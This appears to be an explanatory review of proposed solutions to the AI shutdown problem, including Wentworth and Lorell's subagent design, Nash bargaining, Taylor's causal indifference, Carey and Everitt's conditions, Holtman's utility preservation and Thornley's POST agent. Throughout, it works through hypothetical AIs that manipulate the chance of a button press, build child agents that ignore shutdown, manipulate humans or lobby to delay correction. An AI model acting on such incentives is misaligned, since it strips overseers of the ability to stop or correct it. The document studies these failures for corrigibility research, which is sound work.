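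False certainty also led to the first-round deal to ignore the button for ever. The extended design's extra subagents block that deal only while there are press times left on the list. After the last press time passes, the only subagent left is the one that expects no press, so the list has to cover the AI's whole working life.

### Investments and the default action

Thornley asked whether the vetoes would prevent the AI from making any long-term investment. Suppose that, without a shutdown, the default action gives the AI 0 at every step, while investing gives it −1 at the first step and 10 at each step after that:

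- Default: (0, 0, 0, 0, ...)
- Invest: (−1, 10, 10, 10, ...)

After ten steps the investment has earned 89. If an early shutdown is unlikely and the AI's goals are roughly right, the operators will want the AI to invest. But a subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step expects −1 from investing and 0 from not investing, so it vetoes the investment.

Wentworth replied that these are values of u1, and that the shutdown subagent uses u2, which may rank the two actions differently. He is right, and his reply defeats the example as Thornley stated it. If u2 ignores money, the shutdown subagent has no reason to veto spending it. But a similar problem arises if u2 rewards a shutdown that leaves little behind. The investment might be a factory that takes a year to build, and stopping work after a month would leave an unfinished building. If u2 is −0.5 for that outcome and 0 for doing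 nothing, the shutdown subagent vetoes the factory.

The task subagent could try to win the shutdown subagent's consent by adding something to the plan that raises u2. But such an addition may not exist, and Wentworth and Lorell list this difficulty first among the new problems their design creates. The obvious safe default is to do nothing. The AI will do something else only if u2 ranks another action above doing nothing, and it is not clear why a utility function for shutting down would do so. The earlier example assumed that an obedient child agent raises u2 from 0 to 3.

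This difficulty doesn't arise in the example in *Why Not Subagents?*, where Wentworth and Lorell choose a pizza together and get plain cheese if they can't agree. Both like cheese least, so both prefer any other topping. A default that both subagents dislike would also get the AI to act, but the subagents would then approve anything even slightly better than that bad default. The default sets the standard of safety for everything the AI does at the first step, so the designers can't make the default much worse without weakening the veto.

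A commenter suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding another action, "do nothing and give the shutdown subagent +1 reward", so that the default would no longer be the shutdown subagent's favourite outcome. But the subagents can agree to choose between actions at random, which lets the reward offset harmful actions. If the AI takes the rewarded action one time in three and builds the factory otherwise, expected u2 is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0, the same as the default. Building the child agent that ignores the button scores −5, so expected u2 is also 0 if the AI does that one time in six and takes the rewarded action otherwise. Another commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the shutdown problem itself. That may be too pessimistic, but nobody in the discussion offered a u2 and a default that work together.

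### Nash bargaining

Wentworth and Lorell did not specify how the subagents reach agreement. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried a standard method. John Nash proved that only one compromise between two parties satisfies four conditions:

- Changing the units in which a party measures utility makes no difference.
- Neither party could do better without the other doing worse.
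- Adding options that the parties reject makes no difference.
- Swapping the parties' labels makes no difference.

The compromise maximises the product of their utilities. In A.H.'s version, the AI maximises the expected value of u1 × u2, with both utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

Multiplying u1 by u2 makes the AI obey the button if u2 is 0 whenever the AI ignores a press. The product is then 0 too, however high u1 is, so the AI will shut down, provided u1 is not also 0 after a shutdown.

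The problem arises at the first step, where the AI can have a reason to make a button press more likely. Suppose u1 is 0.8 if the AI shuts down and 1 if it carries on, while u2 is 1 after an obeyed press and 0.5 without a press. The product is then 0.8 with a press and 0.5 without one. If the chance of a press is 10%, the expected product is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. Now suppose the AI can raise that chance to 20% through an action that lowers both products by 0.02. The expected product becomes 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.54, so the AI takes the action.

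More generally, let p be the chance of a press, P the payoff with a press and N the payoff without one, where P is larger than N. Manipulation raises p by δ and lowers the payoffs by ε and Δ respectively. The AI gains if

(p + δ)(P − ε) + (1 − p − δ)(N − Δ) > pP + (1 − p)N,

which A.H. rearranges, for small losses, into

δ > [εp + Δ(1 − p)] / (P − N + Δ − ε).

In the example the right-hand side is 0.02/0.3, so manipulation benefits the AI if it raises the chance of a press by more than about 6.7 percentage points. If N is larger than P, the AI will instead give up some utility to prevent the press. Only equal payoffs remove the incentive, and keeping them equal requires something like utility indifference, which has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

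A.H. did not present this as a refutation and admitted not fully understanding the counterfactual part of Wentworth and Lorell's design. Wentworth replied that the main thing missing was the do-operators, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

The reply succeeds because, with the do-operators restored, the chance of a button press doesn't enter the calculation. Nash's method multiplies two expected gains over the default, the task subagent's with the button unpressed and the shutdown subagent's with it pressed. In the earlier example, building the obedient child scores 9 × 3 = 27, and building it while blocking the button scores 8 × 3 = 24, so the AI leaves the button alone.

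Nash's method also limits the gamble in which the AI sometimes builds the child that ignores the button. With equal bargaining power, any chance of building that child lowers the product. A generalised version of the method gives each party's utility an exponent that represents its share of the power. The gamble then becomes attractive only if the task subagent has more than 96% of the power. At 99%, the AI would build the disobedient child about 28% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell's plan to give the task subagent most of the power is therefore tolerable in this example, as long as its share does not exceed 96%.

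### Threats and vetoes

A commenter asked what bargaining power could mean when every subagent has a veto. A subagent might demand an equal share of the benefits and threaten to veto everything otherwise. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how the subagent expects the others to respond. If two subagents commit to incompatible demands, the AI is stuck with the default.

Nash's method gives bargaining power a definite meaning and leaves the vetoes in place, but it works only if the subagents submit to it and don't make threats of their own. The commenter considered three other remedies and found faults in all of them. Dividing up computing time instead of votes would make the AI's behaviour more chaotic. Vetoes that sometimes fail would weaken the protection against disobedient child agents and still leave room for threats. Giving the subagents beliefs that make threats look unprofitable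 might mislead the AI when it deals with similar agents in the outside world.

Another commenter expected the subagents to try to murder each other before the button was pressed, to get rid of the veto. The bet on the button weakens this motive, because each subagent already expects full control at the second step, but doesn't remove it, because the first action can include building powerful child agents. Wentworth and Lorell had listed subagents breaking out and acting independently among the problems they did not try to solve.

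Adding subagents makes agreement harder, which was the point of the earlier objection about 1,024 vetoes. One reply was that subagents for neighbouring press times have nearly the same goals, so they become more alike as their number grows. This is a good answer for press times, because it undermines the assumption that each veto is an independent risk. The critic accepted that something like it might work there, but had other instructions in mind, such as building a fusion power plant, baking a chocolate cake or starting a pottery company. Subagents for those instructions have much less in common. The person who replied also doubted whether an AI with a continuous range of press times would still leave its operators alone.

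Another commenter proposed replacing the subagents with a single agent that chooses the best action it can find that beats the default under every expected utility. In the earlier example, it could maximise u1 among the actions that also improve on the default for u2, and would build the obedient child. This design has no subagents to threaten or murder each other, and the designers could forbid the agent to gamble on a disobedient child. However, they would have to program the switch to u2 after a button press, which the subagents arrange for themselves by betting. If the single agent keeps the do-operators, it will still buy the bookmaker's tickets, and it still needs a default that is not the best option under u2.

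## Was the idea new, and what became of it?

Wentworth and Lorell's central device, setting the button with the do-operator instead of predicting it, was about eight years old when they used it. In the discussion of their post, Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that their design closely resembled one by Jessica Taylor. Carey and Everitt had analysed Taylor's design the year before in *Human Control* (2023), under the name "causal indifference", and dated it to 2016. A commenter found other precedents in an old comment by Nate Soares and a paper by Stuart Armstrong, but had seen none that used subagents.

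### Taylor's weighted sum

Taylor's agent is a single maximiser. Apart from a constant factor, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gives its objective as

q × E[u1 | do(button = unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[u2 | do(button = pressed)],

where the designers choose q between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of sum that Wentworth expected the two subagents to maximise between them, with the task subagent's share of the bargaining power in place of q.

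The two designs also behave alike once the button's state is known. Taylor's agent cares only about worlds where a hidden mechanism has fixed the button's state. If it sees a pressed button, the only such worlds left are those where u2 counts, so it shuts down without needing a bet. Before that, Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knew which utility function to pursue. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents have a similar reason to wait, because each expects full control later.

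Wentworth and Lorell added the veto. In the earlier example, the child agent that ignores the button scores 10 on u1 and −5 on u2, while the obedient child scores 9 and 3. Taylor's agent builds the disobedient child if q is above 8/9, or about 89%, because the gain in u1 then outweighs the loss in u2. As q approaches 1, the objective becomes a variant of utility indifference, which has the same fault. A shutdown subagent with a veto would never accept a certain disobedient child, though it might accept a gamble that could produce one.

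### What Carey and Everitt proved

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window when the user does. They wanted to know when such a system leaves the human in control, and proposed three conditions:

- The AI and its child agents always shut down when the human asks.
- The human asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down has a higher expected utility for them than letting the AI continue.
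- Shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome. This stops the AI from making itself indispensable.

They proved that an AI meeting all three gives the human an expected utility of at least zero.

Carey and Everitt then tested a version of Taylor's agent with equal weights and a simple u2, which is 0 after a shutdown and −k if the AI or any child agent keeps running. In the example, the disobedient child gains 1 unit of u1, so if it is certain to ignore the button, any k above 1 makes the obedient child the better choice. In general, a large enough k outweighs anything the AI could gain by disobeying. The agent then meets all three conditions, provided that obedience is possible and that an agent of this kind leaves the human vigilant and does not become indispensable. Utility indifference needs the stronger assumption that the agent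 can still obey after anything it does in pursuit of its task, which is false once it has built a child that ignores the button.

The result makes the vetoes look less necessary. With this u2, Taylor's agent can do useful work without a default action. Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown subagent, by contrast, would get its highest possible score, 0, from doing nothing. But k can be hard to choose. If the disobedient child ignored the button only one time in a thousand, k would have to exceed 1,000 to rule it out. An agent with a very large k might behave like the one Soares and colleagues warned about, which keeps using resources to check that it can still shut down.

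The assumption about the human is weaker still, and Carey and Everitt gave a case where it fails. In their example, a human is equally likely to want the AI on or off. Manipulating the human brings the AI some extra reward, but can also stop the human from asking for a shutdown they want. Taylor's agent manipulates the human because the do-operator makes it ignore the effect on the request but still count the extra reward. It obeys every request it receives, yet the human's expected utility is −0.25, which is worse than if the agent had shut down. Wentworth and Lorell's AI would also manipulate the human unless u2 counted manipulation as a loss, just as it would build a factory across the button's cable.

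Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. This avoids the problem, but applying the algorithm directly requires the human's true utility function, and anyone who had that could build an AI to maximise it. Taylor had traced her design's faults to its disregard for the worlds most likely to be real. She thought a method without causal counterfactuals would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

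### The dispute over Holtman's solution

A commenter asked whether Wentworth and Lorell knew that the 2015 version of the problem already had a solution. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman claimed to meet all five of the 2015 requirements with a more elaborate form of utility indifference.

Holtman's example is a car factory that an AI runs for 25 steps. At each step the AI can make ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after six steps unless the AI gets them to delay. Without a correction, the AI makes nine petrol cars instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for a delay.

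The correction is a single extra reward, given when the button is pressed. It equals the value of the remaining steps under the old rewards minus their value under the new ones. Leaving aside the discount that Holtman applies to later rewards, the AI earns 120 before the press and 190 from electric cars afterwards, and the correction adds 380 − 190 = 190. The total is 500, the same as 25 steps of petrol cars would have earned. The AI therefore gains nothing by delaying the press, and would lose a car by lobbying. In Holtman's simulations the corrected AI did not lobby, however effective lobbying would have been.

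Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that it basically didn't work. He argued that before the button is pressed, the AI plans as if it will pursue u1 forever, so it has no reason to build child agents that will stop. The commenter replied that a simple version of Holtman's AI is indifferent to whether its child agents can be stopped, and that a fuller version builds only ones that can. The commenter said that Holtman's simulation showed this, so anyone who disagreed must think the simulation had a bug or misrepresented the problem. The commenter offered to program any counterexample Wentworth could devise.

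Wentworth proposed a case in which the AI builds one of two machines at the start and makes no choices after that. The first machine makes a petrol car at every step forever. The second makes petrol cars until people press the button and electric cars from then on. Wentworth predicted that the AI would prefer the first machine, which does not respond to the button, rather than be indifferent between the two.

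Holtman's definitions support this prediction for the simple version. With 25 steps and a press after the sixth, again without the discount, the values are:

| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Six petrol cars before the press | 12 | 12 |
| Nineteen cars after the press | −38 | 19 |
| Correction | 38 − (−38) = 76 | 19 − 19 = 0 |
| Total | 50 | 31 |

The correction cancels the loss from making unwanted petrol cars, then adds the value those cars would have had if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues found this same fault in utility indifference. The commenter may still be right about an AI that keeps control of the factory. The correction would then be calculated as if the AI could go back to making petrol cars whichever machine it had built, so the choice of machine would matter less.

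Wentworth was less confident that the counterexample defeats the fuller version, which has a second correction. The discussion includes no simulation of the two machines, so he and the commenter never settled the point.

Wentworth and the commenter did agree about some of the paper's weaknesses. Wentworth complained that Holtman added a patch whenever a new failure appeared, and the commenter also found patches of this kind unsatisfying. One patch penalizes the AI by 10,000 for changing its own reward function. In the simulations, it raised the bribe needed to make the AI give up its correction from 6 petrol cars to 5,006, so a large enough bribe would still work.

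Holtman's AI shares another limit with Wentworth and Lorell's. Both leave the button alone only if interfering has a disadvantage. Holtman's AI neither pressed nor disabled the button when doing so cut car production by 1% for one step, but it interfered when that raised production by 1%. Holtman also reports that a follow-up paper found a case where an agent provably meets all the requirements and is still less corrigible than its designers would like, so more work would have been needed even if the commenter was entirely right.

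### Wentworth and Lorell's later approach

Wentworth was still defending the design after A.H. published the Nash bargaining version on 25 January 2024. By June, Wentworth and Lorell were approaching corrigibility differently. Their post *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* suggests that something is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool, like a screwdriver. It does not mention the January proposal or assume that a corrigible system maximises utility.

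The argument starts from how people plan. Someone who decides to decorate a flat with paintings can decide later how to attach them to the wall. A tool fills similar gaps in many different plans, so it must not disturb the rest of any of them. A screwdriver that shoots flames from its handle is a bad tool because someone may want to use it in a wooden building. Most tasks also go better if the user can tell what is happening and correct it, as when a drill lets the user feel a screw start to resist.

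Wentworth and Lorell observed that an everyday goal such as buying yoghurt comes with unstated conditions, including not spending all one's savings and not dying. A good tool therefore doesn't harm its users as a side effect. The January design left open the danger of such harm, since a utility function for yoghurt would omit these conditions unless someone wrote them in.

But they offered tool-ness as a way to understand corrigibility, and gave no mechanism for building it into an AI. They still had to work out which patterns in the world people recognise as subproblems, side effects or chances to correct something, and they hoped eventually to use the answer to prove safety properties. Under this approach, users also can't simply ask a corrigible AI to solve AI alignment, because a tool cannot do a job that its user is confused about.

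An early version of this interest in parts and wholes appears in the January post, where Wentworth and Lorell speculated that any agent made of parts needs its parts to be corrigible, or it would end up fighting itself. They offered the following only as an argument they could imagine someone making. An operator treats their own instructions as free choices when planning. If a subsystem treated different things as free, a trader could exploit the mismatch, so the subsystem should treat the instructions as free too. A system that nobody can exploit should behave like a market, which suggests a market of subagents, each assuming a different instruction. The later post does not take up this argument.

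Wentworth and Lorell changed their approach but did not retract the proposal. As of July 2026, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* had the same wording as in May 2024, with no correction added. In their tool-ness post, they do not say that the subagent design failed. Two later posts, a research plan from December 2024 and an essay on the alignment problem from January 2025, link to the tool-ness post.

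### Reception and rival designs

The editors of LessWrong, the forum where the proposal appeared, put it on their curated list. They welcomed it as a modest step forward on an old problem, but worried that both subagents might favour killing people quickly even if that did not affect the button.

A long review of writing on corrigibility, published later in 2024, was more critical. The reviewer agreed that an AI built this way would not try to change the chance of the button being pressed, and would not build child agents that obviously disregarded the button, but objected that the subagents could still agree on something terrible. For example, if u1 rewards paperclips and u2 rewards suspending the original AI, both subagents would favor a successor that suspends the original at once and then fills the universe with paperclips.

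This works only because that u2 ignores what the successor does. Carey and Everitt's u2 would penalise the successor for continuing to run after the button is pressed, so the shutdown subagent would veto it. Still, the example shows how much the design depends on u2 being written well. The reviewer preferred to train an AI to care about its relationship with the people it serves, including their ability to correct it, rather than give it special assumptions about a button.

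Thornley also kept to a single agent, and proposed training it to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. For example, an agent that discovers facts would prefer five discoveries to four if both lives were the same length. It would have no preference between five discoveries in a short life and any number in a longer one.

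Wentworth said that Thornley's work had prompted the idea of using subagents for corrigibility, but could not say how the two designs were related. The main difference is that Thornley's POST agent doesn't need false assumptions about the button, because it has no preference about when it shuts down.

The designs look more alike when there are several possible shutdown times. At each possible time, Thornley's rule of Timestep Dominance compares two options, and the extended subagent design compares an action with the default. Both comparisons leave many choices undecided. Thornley and Petersen let the agent settle these by maximising expected utility, and Wentworth and Lorell leave them to bargaining.

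The two designs also differ in how they handle child agents. The 2024 reviewer imagined a case in which a safe child agent takes 99,000 keystrokes to write and an unsafe one takes 55,000, so Thornley's agent might write the unsafe one just to save effort. As the reviewer understood Thornley's answer, the operators can tell the agent to build only corrigible children, and it will have no particular reason to resist. Thornley added that hiding an unsafe child from them would not be worth it for the agent. The reviewer doubted that training the agent to follow such an instruction would be any easier than training it to be corrigible. Wentworth and Lorell's veto is meant for this situation and needs no instruction, but it works only if u2 ranks the unsafe child below the default.
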